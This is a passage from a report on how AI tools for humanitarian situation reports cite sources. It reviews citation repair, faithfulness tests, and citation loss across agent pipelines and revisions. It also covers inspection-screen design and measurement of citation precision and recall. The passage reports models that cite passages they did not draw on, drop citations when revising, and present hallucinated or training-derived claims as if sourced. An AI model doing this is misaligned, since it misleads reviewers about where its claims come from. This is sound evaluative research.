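Citations are worth correcting afterwards even if the model has already supplied some. Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *CiteFix*, studied the errors of a RAG product they were developing at Amazon. With one of their models, about 80 per cent of the facts that the cited documents didn't support were in another document the tool had retrieved. In most cases, then, the model had cited the wrong document rather than invented the fact.

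Decostanzi and colleagues adapted one of the CiteFix corrections for their tool, which comes from the ISI Foundation in Turin. The tool groups passages about an emergency by subject, and a model writes questions about each group, as in an earlier tool, SmartBook. A second model removes questions that are vague, political, about the distant future or past, or about the wrong country. For each remaining question, the tool retrieves passages using several rewordings of it, and a model writes an answer with citations, which the tool then corrects.

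The tool cuts the answer into claims, using the citation markers as boundaries, and scores the retrieved passages against each claim:

> score = 0.8 × word overlap of claim and passage + 0.2 × similarity of question and passage

Word overlap is the number of distinct words the claim and the passage share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It ranges from 0, when they share no words, to 1, when they use the same set of words. Similarity measures how close the question and the passage are in meaning. The tool cites the passage with the highest score if that score exceeds a set threshold.

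In an invented example, the model has written "Floods killed 12 people in Garissa", and the tool is choosing between two passages. Both have a similarity of 0.7 to the question.

| Passage | Shared words | Different words in total | Word overlap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Twelve residents of Garissa died when the river burst its banks" | 1 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| B: "Floods killed 21 people in Garissa" | 5 | 7 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

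The rule picks passage B by a wide margin, even though passage A supports the death toll and B contradicts it. A shares only the word "Garissa" with the claim. B has every word except the number, and the rule gives the number no more weight than the word "in". If the model had originally cited A, the repair would have replaced a good citation with a bad one.

The tool would need a firm rule that a passage can't be cited for a figure it doesn't contain. That would eliminate B, and the tool would cite A if A's score passed the threshold. If it didn't, the claim would have no citation, which would at least alert a reviewer. Converting "twelve" to "12" wouldn't be enough, since it would raise A's score to only about 0.25. A better match with the question would hardly help, since even a perfect similarity of 1 would add only 0.06.

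Such a rule would reject some good evidence. A report may give a total of 12 deaths by adding seven from one passage to five from another, though neither passage contains the number 12. In these cases, a person or a second model could judge whether the passages together support the claim.

With real passages the scores would also be lower. The system's passages are four sentences long, so one might contain 70 different words. If it contains every word of a ten-word claim, the overlap is only 10 divided by 70, which adds 0.11 to the score. A question similarity of 0.7 adds 0.14. So the question can matter more than its weight of 0.2 suggests, and a passage that broadly fits the question gets a higher score for every claim in the answer.

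*CiteFix* also shows that this kind of rule can make citations worse. On 50 test questions, a similar combination of keywords and question similarity raised the accuracy of one model's answers by 15.5 per cent. But another model, which cited much better to begin with, fell from 21 per cent above the first model's original accuracy to 10.5 per cent above it. Its share of correctly cited facts also dropped, so the rule must have replaced some right citations with wrong ones.

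A team should therefore compare citations before and after the repair, using the model it plans to run, and repeat the comparison whenever it changes models. Decostanzi and colleagues report no such comparison. Their annotators judged that about three-quarters of the final citations fully supported their claims, but it is unclear whether the repair raised or lowered that figure.

### Where a claim can be found and where it came from

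Even when matching finds a passage that fully supports a claim, the model may have taken the claim from somewhere else. Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" if the passage supports the statement and also influenced the model when it wrote the statement. A citation that the tool attaches afterwards can't show how the model arrived at the claim, because the tool chooses the passage independently of the writing.

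Citations that the model writes itself can have the same problem. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" from its training, and then cites whichever document mentions Berlin. If that document calls Berlin the capital, the citation looks the same as a faithful one.

To test for this, Wallat and colleagues took a few words from an answer by Command R+, added them to a document that the model had not cited for that statement, and asked the question again. The added words were typically a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", which does not support any claim. The model cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time when it was a random one, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

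Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with smaller models and added a control. In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the model's answer to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman series. The model gave almost the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the article on Ledger was still available.

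For relevant but uncited passages, this happened to 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 3 per cent on a set based on web pages. The control also raises doubts about the earlier 55 per cent. When Khan and Bhuyan counted any citation of a passage that the model had already used elsewhere, the rate was 79 to 90 per cent. It was 100 per cent without the added words, so the added words did not cause the high rate. They also tested three models trained further to search and answer correctly, and found that the training had not made the citations more faithful.

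These experiments show that matching words can lead a model to cite one passage over a better one. They don't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, because ordinary documents contain no planted phrases. Humanitarian documents do have similar overlaps in wording, though, because agencies copy sentences from each other and successive updates repeat the same place names and descriptions with new figures.

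Research on a model's internal workings supports the same conclusion. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones affected whether the model started a citation or ended the sentence.

An important early signal indicated that a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. Swapping this signal alone could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. Signals at the point where the model answered mattered less than van Dort and Heuss would expect if the citation reflected how the model found its answer. They studied one small model and mostly questions about single facts, so larger models may work differently. But if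 the finding holds more widely, a model might cite last month's bulletin on Belmora for this month's figure because all the names match.

A citation can name a different document from the one the model took the claim from. This may not matter to a reviewer who only wants to know whether the claim has support, but it matters when a publisher withdraws a document. The agency then needs to find every claim that depended on that document, and searching the citations will miss any that the model attributed to another. The mismatch also matters when fixing the tool, because a developer who trusts the citation may spend a day examining the wrong document.

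A log of the passages the model received at each step narrows the search for a claim's source. A developer can also test a headline figure, such as 4,200, by changing it to 4,700 in a test copy of the cited passage and running the same step again. If the new draft still gives 4,200 and cites the same passage, the model got the number from somewhere else.

### What happens when a tool summarises its own summaries

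Citations can also get lost in long reports, which a tool usually writes in layers. It answers questions, summarises the answers by topic, and then writes an overview. Suppose one answer cites passage 3 for 4,200 displaced people in Belmora, and another cites passage 7 for 1,100 in a neighbouring district. The topic summary might give a total of 5,300 and cite both passages. The overview might then round this to "more than 5,000 people are displaced" and cite only passage 3. A reader who opens passage 3 finds 4,200 and can't tell whether the overview is wrong or a citation is missing.

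Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for such losses in three systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. In these systems, several AI agents work in sequence, each reading what the previous one wrote. A model checked a sample of each agent's output against that agent's input and recorded whether the content was faithful and whether the citations were kept. Its verdicts exactly matched those of human checkers in 76 per cent of cases, so the figures below are approximate.

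In the AI-Q system, extracts from single pages had errors 3.8 per cent of the time. In summaries of all the pages a search returned, 62 per cent of sampled sentences were wrong or badly cited. In the research notes written from those summaries, the figure was 71 per cent. Combining several documents seems to cause more errors than summarising does, since another system, MS-Agent, made errors in only 0.9 per cent of its summaries of single pages.

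The last agent, which assembles the report, introduced 85 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, most of them citation problems. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's own internal notes instead of a source document, so readers could not trace the claim to its source even if the note was accurate.

Two simple changes to AI-Q seemed to help. In one, the last agent received the original extracts instead of the research notes. The share of claims with full support rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent, and the share of citations that supported their claim rose from 87.6 to 94.1 per cent. In the other, Hirsch and colleagues added a sentence instructing the agent not to use information without a citation, which raised the share of fully supported claims by about as much. The tests used only 50 questions, so these five-point gains could partly be chance. They also left out tables, which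 often contain the key figures in situation reports.

Decostanzi and colleagues take both precautions to some extent. They instruct the model to preserve every citation when it summarises the answers. The model writes the executive summary directly from the passages behind the answers, skipping the intermediate layers. At the end, the tool renumbers the citations and merges duplicates. A mistake in this step could link a series of citations to the wrong passages, so each passage should keep a permanent identifier, with the visible numbers added last.

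Citations can also disappear when someone asks the tool to revise a draft. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with five report-writing agents in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*. When asked simply to reflect on its report and revise it, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research returned a report with no citations 68 per cent of the time. The other agents lost much less, but when OpenAI's agent was asked to change only the format, the share of its cited claims that had support still fell by 9 to 20 percentage points, depending on the questions.

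Chen and colleagues tried giving the agents a detailed plan of the edits and handing the revision to a separate model. Both helped to preserve the content, but neither reliably protected the citations. People often ask for a shorter version or for bullet points in the last hour before a situation report goes out. The tool should compare the citations before and after each revision, list any that have disappeared or moved, and recheck the changed sentences.

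Some tools can combine structured records instead of rewriting text. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models*, a study of ReliefWeb reports from 2000 to 2024, uses a model to extract records of cause and effect. Each record contains a form of aid, an outcome, the direction and strength of the effect, and the snippet of text it came from. On 100 reports annotated by experts, the best commercial model scored 90.7 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong extractions, and a small open model with extra training scored 94.2 per cent.

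A formula then combines the records into a score, grouping them by disaster and source and weighting each group equally so that a heavily reported disaster doesn't dominate. For cash assistance and food-related outcomes, the level-of-evidence score was 0.865, interpreted in the study as strong agreement that cash helps. The snippets don't prove that the cash caused the improvement, since the reports may be wrong about that. But someone who doubts the score can list the records used to calculate it and read the snippet for each one, which no model has rewritten.

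## Building the screen on which users inspect sources

Even if a tool stores a correct link for every claim, a reviewer may not be able to check the draft before its deadline. If checking one figure means opening a twelve-page bulletin and searching it, most figures will probably go unchecked. The inspection view, the part of the screen where a user reads the passages behind a report, largely determines how long each check takes and what the reviewer notices.

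SmartBook, a research tool that drafts situation reports from news articles, is a good case to study because its developers designed the screen with people who write such reports. *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. The people consulted were military intelligence analysts, not aid workers. The tool ran on older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so its error rates are a poor guide to current tools, but what the analysts wanted from the screen has probably dated less.

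### What intelligence analysts asked for

Gangi Reddy and colleagues began by interviewing ten analysts over two weeks. Eight judged an AI system much as they would a colleague, by whether its information was dependable, whether they could follow its reasoning and whether it relied on verifiable facts. Four of the ten wanted a say in everything from the choice of sources to the report's narrative. The other six preferred to let the tool work and then review the result, as they would a junior colleague's draft.

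The same analysts then took part in design sessions. They talked through a storyboard of the steps in writing a report and practised those steps on sample situations, using search engines and chatbots. They asked for a screen that follows the order in which they work, and for sources they can trace. The resulting screen has eight features:

1. A timeline, divided into two-week periods.
2. Questions about each major event, which serve as section headings.
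3. A summary that answers each question.
4. A control for the length of the summary, from two or three sentences to two paragraphs.
5. A list of the source passages behind the summary.
6. A link between each passage and the matching fragment of the summary.
7. Details of the source.
8. The surrounding text from which the tool extracted the passage.

The extracted passages that Gangi Reddy and colleagues call "claims" are sentences from news articles, not statements in the generated report. A user who doubts a sentence in the report about drone attacks can find the linked passage, see which outlet published it, and read the surrounding sentences in the article.

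None of the eight features lets a user remove a source and have the tool rewrite the summary. Four of the analysts wanted this kind of control, and a humanitarian tool needs it for cases like the government propaganda in GANNET's material on Myanmar.

In the user study, the ten analysts explored SmartBook on their own before anyone showed them how to get from an answer to its sources. All ten found the key features, and seven strongly agreed that most analysts would learn the tool very quickly. They examined the sources closely at first, but less so as they got used to the tool. Eight thought the information was accurate and reliable.

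That confidence looks premature, because in an automated check of SmartBook's summaries, the cited passages fully supported only 69 per cent of the sentences. The checking model makes mistakes, and Decostanzi and colleagues got a better result when they ran SmartBook with a newer model, finding full or partial support for 84 per cent of the 150 claims they examined. Even so, an easy-to-use screen can make people comfortable with a tool whose citations fairly often fail to support its claims.

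Two decision-makers from Canadian government boards also tried SmartBook. They mostly read the summaries, and cared more about getting information quickly and in the right format than about tracing it. This is a reason to build both a clean report for readers and a denser screen for the people who prepare it.

### Organising sources by question, claim or document

SmartBook and FloodBrain's "inspect" view both group passages by question. This suits people who are still writing, since they start from questions such as what people need and who is providing it. It suits reviewers less well, because they start from a sentence in the draft and may not know which question produced it.

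A screen organised by claim lists the report's statements in order, each with its source passages. One organised by document lists each source with all the claims that depend on it, which helps when a publisher corrects a bulletin or someone wants to know how much of the report rests on one government's figures.

*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the arrangement of sources matters. Eighteen people did ten tasks with a summary and a collection of 60 news articles, then repeated this with two other collections. The articles were arranged differently each time: in a plain list, in a layout that placed each article near the related part of the summary, or on a map that placed similar articles close together.

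The average score was 6.3 out of ten with the list, and both the map and arranging the articles by the summary raised it to 8.6. Arranging the articles by the summary was also the fastest, taking 8.2 minutes, compared with 10.7 for the map and 12.3 for the list.

Most of the gain came from tasks about subject matter, such as working out which topics the articles covered. The arrangement made little difference when people had to find the claim that the articles contradicted or the one with no evidence. When they had to pick out the articles relevant to a sentence, arranging by the summary made them more confident but no more accurate. So a good layout can help a reviewer find the right document, but it doesn't make comparing that document with the claim any easier.

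The map also lets users see what a summary leaves out. In one example from Xu and colleagues, 26 of the 60 articles formed a group on scientific subjects that the summary largely omitted. Users can't find such a gap from a list of citations, because the list contains only what the tool cited.

Decostanzi and colleagues' tool lets users view the text as questions and answers or as summaries, grouped either by subtopic or by the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Humanitarian experts who compared the tool with SmartBook valued being able to switch between these four views, and their comments suggest that no single view is best for everyone. SmartBook did well on ease of use, partly because it had discarded many small groups of documents and so produced shorter, simpler reports. All four views in Decostanzi and colleagues' tool group the text by subject, so none lists the claims that depend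 on a particular document.

Each stored link joins a claim, a passage and a document, so a tool can generate any of these arrangements from the same records. Developers only have to choose which one users see first. Someone signing off a report should probably start with the claims in the order they appear in the text.

### A link, a passage or the passage in context

Most systems cite a whole document or a paragraph, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, and fewer cite a sentence or smaller passage. Providing only a link to a document takes the least work to build and raises the fewest copyright problems, but users have to leave the tool to read the source. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that displayed the evidence on the same screen instead, partly because outside pages might change or disappear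 and partly to keep participants from drifting into other reading. Both reasons also apply to a reviewer with a deadline.

Deciding how much text to display is harder. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a study in which eight people used a tool called BLIP to check AI answers about documents such as police reports and company accounts. They didn't always need the context that BLIP supplied. For example, they could tell without seeing the company's name that a sentence about the number of people "we employed" referred to Amazon. Participants found long passages hard to interpret and wanted the key sentences highlighted.

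Readers of situation reports can't rely on guesses like that. In OCHA's passage about the 47 injured Palestinians, for example, the neighbouring sentences would not have included the place or the dates. The inspection view should therefore show a passage's headings and labels as well as the sentences around it.

A tool can also reveal the context in steps. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces expandable citations for AI answers about scientific papers. When the user clicks on a sentence, the tool splits it into separate claims and shows how many excerpts support and contradict each one, then the excerpts themselves. From an excerpt, the user can open the paper at the highlighted passage, next to a short explanation of how the passage bears on the claim.

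Fifteen students spent ten minutes examining one claim with the expandable citations and ten minutes examining another with a chatbot that answers questions about papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average of 4.0 for the expandable citations and 2.9 for the chatbot, and the marks for faithfulness to the evidence showed the same difference. On a test of which evidence they had come across, the students scored 51 per cent with the expandable citations and 17 per cent with the chatbot, but the test favoured the expandable citations because its items came from their display.

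When an excerpt relies on another paper, the user can expand it to see the relevant excerpts from that paper. This feature seems particularly suitable for humanitarian news. A reviewer reading Pajhwok's article on disasters in Afghanistan, for example, could open OCHA's original figure underneath it. But the feature takes a lot of work to build. Even after some searching by hand, Kambhamettu, Hwang and their colleagues covered only about three-quarters of the papers that such excerpts referred to, and a news article may name an agency without identifying the report. Their system was also too slow for existing AI search tools.

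The best place for the sources seems to depend on how many there are. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, had 372 people write short essays on US policy questions with help from a chatbot. Different groups saw source details in a list they had to open, in a card that popped up over the citation, at the end of each answer, or in a sidebar level with the citation. A language model scored the essays for critical thinking.

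When the chatbot gave few citations, people with the sidebar wrote worse essays than people with the closed list, but when it gave many, they wrote better ones. On the score for combining several sources, He and Liu estimate that the sidebar group overtook the closed-list group at roughly 22 citations over the whole conversation. An advantage of the pop-up cards was that people who used them often went straight back to writing after citing a source.

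A situation report can easily have more than 22 citations, so a sidebar is probably better for reviewing one, while pop-up cards may be enough for a short public summary. The evidence is indirect because the participants were writing essays, not checking a finished text.

### Highlighting the matching words

Linking phrases in a summary to the matching words in its source can make checking much faster. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested such links on medical records. The screen showed a record next to a GPT-4 summary, and hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching words in the record.

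Some of the summaries contained real errors by GPT-4. For these, the links raised the share of questions readers answered correctly from 12.5 to 70 per cent and cut the time per question from 2.9 to 1.8 minutes. When experts had corrected the summaries, the links still saved time, but the rise in correct answers, from 75 to 90 per cent, could have been due to chance.

Gains this large are unlikely for situation reports. The questions in the experiment targeted the errors, and a typical record was only 300 words long, whereas a situation report can draw on dozens of documents. Of 159 links that medical experts checked, 129 were completely correct, 18 differed slightly in meaning and 12 were wrong. Experts needed 10 to 25 minutes to validate one short summary and its links, which would be too slow for a long report.

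Highlights can also make a text seem more reliable than it is. In an experiment described in *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether AI answers to maths and reading questions were correct. Some saw highlights that linked the reasoning in the answer to facts in the question. The highlights cut the average judging time from 62 seconds to 47, but also made students more inclined to believe the answer. A participant in the BLIP study similarly remarked that evidence feels more trustworthy if it contains keywords from the question and answer.

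Tools that highlight matching words can make an error easier to miss. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, which extracts data from scientific papers. For each answer, it retrieves three paragraphs from the original paper, puts the matching words in bold, and gives a graded signal of how closely the texts match. Suppose a situation report has "4,200 families in Belmora district" where the source bulletin has "4,200 people". The number and the district would be in bold, and the reviewer might easily miss that "people" had been changed to "families".

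A safer design would highlight the differences too. Software could compare the numbers, units, places and dates in a claim with those in the passage, and show any that don't match in another colour. It would sometimes flag harmless changes, such as "12" for "twelve", but a reviewer can dismiss those quickly. None of these experiments tested such a design, so a team that builds it should test it on drafts with known errors.

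### Publisher, date and disagreeing sources

SmartBook displays political bias ratings for news outlets from the company AllSides. For a displacement figure, the publisher and the date of the count are more useful, and a proper source record already contains both. The tool should show them beside the claim, because reviewers often won't click to see them.

The same details help when sources disagree. Suppose that a local newspaper, as invented as the Belmora bulletin, gives a higher number of displaced people. The inspection view could put the two side by side:

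| | Relief agency bulletin | Local newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 4,200 people | 5,100 people |
| Who counted | District disaster office | An unnamed official |
| Published | 13 March | 14 March |
| Figures refer to | 12 March | Not stated |
| Coverage | Eleven public shelters, with three villages not yet reached | "The whole district" |

Seen like this, the figures may not conflict. The newspaper's number could include people staying with relatives, or the three villages that the disaster office had not reached. The reviewer can phone the newspaper, or write "at least 4,200" and mention the higher figure. If the screen displayed only the passage that best matched the claim, the reviewer would not know there was a second number.

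The tool has to look for passages that contradict a claim as well as ones that support it. In the system built by Xu and colleagues, which does this, a model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, and the screen shows the labels as colours. In one example, a sentence about Hurricane Harvey correctly describes how the storm gained strength but gives it as Category 5 at landfall, while a source article gives Category 4. The sentence's background is part green and part red, so a reviewer can see, before reading any sources, that something needs attention.

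It's unclear how much the colours help, because all three arrangements in the experiment had them. *Attribution Gradients* offers weak evidence for separating supporting from contradicting excerpts. Eight of the rewritten claims took account of both kinds of excerpt, and six of those came from people using the expandable citations.

Colours could also mislead. For example, OCHA's two totals for aid workers killed in Gaza differ only because of their dates, and a reviewer who saw them labelled red would look for an error that isn't there. The tool should compare the dates and places of figures before it labels them contradictory.

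### Marking claims without a source and adding evidence

In *Traceable Text*, a phrase with no match in the source has no highlight, which is easy to overlook. The tool in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), which answers questions about scientific papers, explicitly marks both the claims in an answer that the papers don't support and the claims in the papers that the answer leaves out.

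In a test of PaperTrail, 26 researchers trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but they didn't edit its text any more heavily. They liked the idea of a detailed breakdown, but it cluttered the screen and made the tool harder to use. A tool for situation reports could start by marking less, for instance only the figures, places and dates that no source passage supports.

Showing users what a draft leaves out may be just as useful. In the SmartBook editing study, an experienced analyst revised 94 summaries until they met professional standards, leaving 15 per cent of them unchanged. Insertions came to 49.6 per cent and deletions to only 2.3 per cent, and the analyst spent most of the effort adding evidence. More than half of the summaries had left out important information from the passages the model had received.

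The small share of deleted text doesn't mean that errors were rare. The same analyst put 18.6 per cent of cases in the category for inaccurate information. Changing a death toll from 21 to 12 alters only two characters, but may be the most important edit in the report. The study also had only one editor, and another might have added much less text.

An inspection view should therefore help people add text as well as check it. Next to each paragraph, it could list the passages the tool retrieved but the draft didn't use, and let the editor insert one with its citation. Otherwise, text the editor adds may have no source. In an example from the study, the analyst added that the low price of certain drones allows Russia to use them in large numbers. A reader might want to check that sentence as much as any the model wrote.

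The screen should mark sentences that a person has added or changed differently from claims for which the tool found no source. An editor may have good evidence that isn't in any document, such as a phone call to the district disaster office, and should be able to record the call as the sentence's source. If someone changes a sentence after the tool has linked it to a source, the old link should carry a warning until someone rechecks it.

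### What three humanitarian tools let readers trace

The tools humanitarian organisations have deployed seem to trace sources more coarsely than the research designs do. One is the operational learning module in GO, the IFRC's online platform for emergency operations. According to the IFRC's guide, the module extracts lessons from the final reports of past operations. Users can filter the lessons by disaster type, sector, year and location. They see the top three insights in each category, longer summaries for particular sectors, and links to the source reports.

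The most specific source a reader can inspect is therefore a whole report, and a reader who doubts a sentence has to search that report for its basis. Displaying excerpts under the summary might not take much more work, because the module already selects them for each topic, favouring recent ones and including at least one per operation.

Readers of OCHA's HDX Signals can't tell from a summary alone even which document a sentence came from. HDX Signals pools public text from the main dataset and linked secondary sources, and GPT-5 writes from the whole pool without being prompted to cite sources. Readers can therefore trace a sentence only to the pool behind the alert, and they have to read the tool's source code to find out what goes into that pool. For displacement alerts, it can include PDFs in languages other than English, so some readers would struggle even if they had the right document.

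The summaries are short and staff review them, so this does less harm than it would in a full situation report. A simple improvement would be to number the texts in the pool and have the model return the numbers of the texts behind each sentence, at least in the version that staff see.

The product page for GANNET's Virtual Assistant, a chatbot for humanitarian analysis, advertises a "Data Explorer" that filters sources by date, country and type. The page lists 875 sources, of which 695 are media outlets, but describes no link from a sentence in an answer to a document or passage. In the Myanmar earthquake report that analysts wrote with GANNET's help, the citations lead to whole documents rather than passages. The filters can show, for example, which sources on Sudan from last week were available to the tool. A user who doubts a sentence could use them to narrow down the sources, but would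 still have to read those sources to find the right passage.

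## Measuring whether the cited passages support the claims

Someone choosing a tool, or deciding how much checking its drafts need, has to know how often the cited passages support its claims, which opening a single citation can't show. They can estimate this by taking a sample of claims, reading the passages cited for each, and counting how many claims are supported. The rules for counting can affect the result almost as much as the choice of tool.

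### Citation precision and recall

Most studies report citation precision and citation recall. Precision is the share of citations whose passage supports the claim beside it. Recall is the share of claims whose cited passages together fully support them.

For the formulas, suppose a text contains n claims. Let F be 1 if a passage, or a set of passages, fully supports a claim, and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

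> citation recall = (sum of F over all claims, testing each claim against all its cited passages together) ÷ n
>
> citation precision = (sum of F over all citations, testing each claim against one cited passage at a time) ÷ total number of citations

Here is an invented answer with three claims and four citations. Passage A comes from the Belmora flood bulletin, and Tarsk is a neighboring district, also invented.

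| Claim | Cited passage | Support from this passage alone | Support from all passages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 12 March, floods had displaced 4,200 people in Belmora | A: 4,200 people displaced in Belmora by 12 March | Full | Full |
| 2. In Belmora and Tarsk together, the total was 5,300 | A: as above | Partial | Full |
| | B: 1,100 people displaced in Tarsk by 12 March | Partial | |
| 3. The floods destroyed 300 homes | C: engineers have begun to inspect homes in Belmora | None | None |

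Recall is two out of three, or 67 per cent. Precision is 25 per cent, because only one of the four citations fully supports its claim by itself. That seems too strict for claim 2, where the reader needs both passages and the tool was right to cite them. If partial support counts, precision is 75 per cent.

The same answer can therefore score 25 or 75, so a published score means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which is about training AI research agents, uses an even looser rule, in which a model accepts a citation if the passage supports "some key points" of the statement. A passage that confirmed the district and the date but not the number could pass.

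A tool can also improve its precision by citing less. If it dropped the citation from claim 3, precision with partial support would rise from 75 to 100 per cent, but the figure of 300 homes would still be unsupported. Recall would stay at 67 per cent if uncited claims count as failures. *DEEPRUBRIC* addresses this by first using a model to judge whether an uncited sentence needs a citation, as one containing a number or a comparison does, unlike a transition between paragraphs. A sentence that needs a citation and lacks one scores zero.

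### The ISI evaluation

The most useful measurement for situation reports comes from Decostanzi and colleagues at the ISI Foundation, who tested their own tool on 13 emergencies. Six were natural disasters, such as floods in Afghanistan, and seven were conflicts or outbreaks of violence, such as the war in Sudan. The tool worked from 1,117 documents. About a dozen annotators who knew the humanitarian field checked 130 of its answers, ten drawn at random from each emergency. Those answers contained 983 claims and 1,146 citations.

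The annotators chose between full, partial and no support. Where two of them checked the same material, they mostly agreed, with agreement scores of 0.90 for precision and 0.81 for recall. For precision, they found that 76.3 per cent of citations fully supported their claims and 5.9 per cent partly did. For recall, they found that 76.4 per cent of claims were fully supported by their citations and 5.9 per cent were partly supported. Precision and recall are almost equal because most claims had only one citation, so both measures depend on whether that citation supports the claim.

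By subtraction, about 18 per cent of the 983 claims, or roughly 174, had no support. In the text of the study, however, Decostanzi and colleagues give 13.4 per cent, or about 131 claims. The difference of 4.3 percentage points equals the share of citations they classed as unnecessary, so they may have left those out of the figure in the text, though the match could be a coincidence. The higher figure is safer for planning because it follows directly from their table of results.

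They also sorted the citation errors by type:

- Incorrect citations made up 5.1 per cent of all citations.
- Inferred citations made up 4.5 per cent. Here the sources point towards the claim, but a reader has to interpret or combine passages to get there.
- Unnecessary citations, which add nothing to the others, made up 4.3 per cent.
- Hallucinations, where no source contains the content, made up 3.0 per cent.

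An unnecessary citation wastes perhaps a minute of the reader's time. An inferred claim may be good analysis that only needs rewording to show the step from source to conclusion. The hallucinations are the dangerous errors, and at this rate a report with 200 citations would contain about six of them. Decostanzi and colleagues also mention "missing citations", which are statements without any support in the retrieved documents, but give no figure for them.

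All the unsupported claims had just one citation. But with 1,146 citations spread over 983 claims, most of the supported claims must have had just one as well, so a reviewer can't use the number of citations to pick out the unsupported ones.

The annotators checked the tool's answers to individual questions but not its summaries. Many readers would start with the executive summary and perhaps read nothing else. Its citations could be better or worse than those in the answers. The research agents described earlier often lost or garbled citations while combining documents, so a team using such a tool should check the summaries separately.

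Decostanzi and colleagues found that 84 per cent of SmartBook's claims had at least partial support. The equivalent figure for their own tool is 82 per cent in the table but 87 per cent in the text, so it scores below or above SmartBook depending on which is correct. The SmartBook sample of 150 claims has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, which is too wide to show which tool did better. The researchers argue that SmartBook had an easier task because it had discarded many of the documents. That is plausible, but they did not test SmartBook on the full set.

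The five humanitarian experts who compared the two tools also rated a plain summariser, without knowing which system had written which report. Four were analysts at UNICEF and one was a technical specialist at Data Friendly Space. None of the three systems got particularly strong ratings for reliability. Decostanzi and colleagues attribute this to the high standards of the field, where a single bad citation can undermine trust in a whole report. The experts' caution seems justified, because more than one claim in six lacked support. Both organisations had advised on the tool's design, which could have inclined the experts to be generous.

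### True claims that nobody can trace

An unsupported claim may still be true, because the model may have learned it in training or guessed correctly. Nemkova, Polat and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Situation Awareness*, give some idea of how often this happens. They built a system for peacebuilding reports with staff of the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and checked its claims in two ways.

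The user picks a country and a period. The system collects news articles, conflict records, ReliefWeb reports and World Bank statistics, and turns the numbers into sentences so that a language model can read them. It then retrieves the ten items closest to a query about conflict and social unrest in that country. The model uses these items to write a report on recent events and trends, and is instructed to cite the exact source of every fact and number.

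The researchers produced 60 reports, using two models and two versions of the instructions for each of 15 combinations of country and period. They checked the claims with VERISCORE, a program that extracts verifiable claims from a text and looks for support in Google search results. They also made a version that searches only the material the system had collected. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

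| Model and instructions | Checked against web search | Checked against the system's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain instructions | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, told to act as a conflict analyst | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, plain instructions | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3, told to act as a conflict analyst | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Llama with plain instructions scored highest on the web check (91) and lowest on the check against the system's evidence (60). If these scores are percentages of claims, at least 31 per cent of its claims had support on the web but none in the system's evidence. Someone who chose a model by the web check alone would have picked the one whose claims were hardest to trace.

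Suppose a draft on the Belmora floods includes the sentence "The river last burst its banks in 2019" and cites the relief agency's bulletin. The sentence may be true, but the bulletin doesn't mention 2019, so a reviewer who opens it can't tell this sentence from an invented one. The reviewer has to find another source or delete the sentence. Letting a model fill gaps from its training data is also risky during an emergency, because that data stops at a fixed date. The model might give the name of last year's health minister, or the number of hospitals before the flood.

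The system's design may have encouraged this. Some reports covered a whole year of conflict using only ten items, and a model that has to describe trends from so little evidence is likely to add information from its training. Giving it more evidence, or letting it leave a section blank, might narrow the gap.

Part of the gap could also come from the checking. A Google search covers far more text than the system had collected, so it is more likely to find a match, including on pages that repeat the same mistake. The modified program may also have missed some evidence. The web score and the other score are therefore only rough measures of truth and traceability, respectively. Still, the checking error would have to be large to explain a difference of 31 points.

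### Checking support by machine

A research project can reasonably use a dozen annotators for 130 answers, but no agency can do that for every weekly report. Software can do much of the same work in two steps.

The first step is to split the text into claims. "Floods displaced 4,200 people in Belmora and closed its hospital" contains two, and the second has to become "Floods closed Belmora's hospital" before anyone can check it by itself. The second step is to decide whether the cited text implies each claim, a relation researchers call entailment. A language model now usually makes this decision, and is then called an automated judge.

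In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used this method on the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending queries and collected 7,583 summaries. A model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited web pages, using five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
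|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses it | 7.0% |

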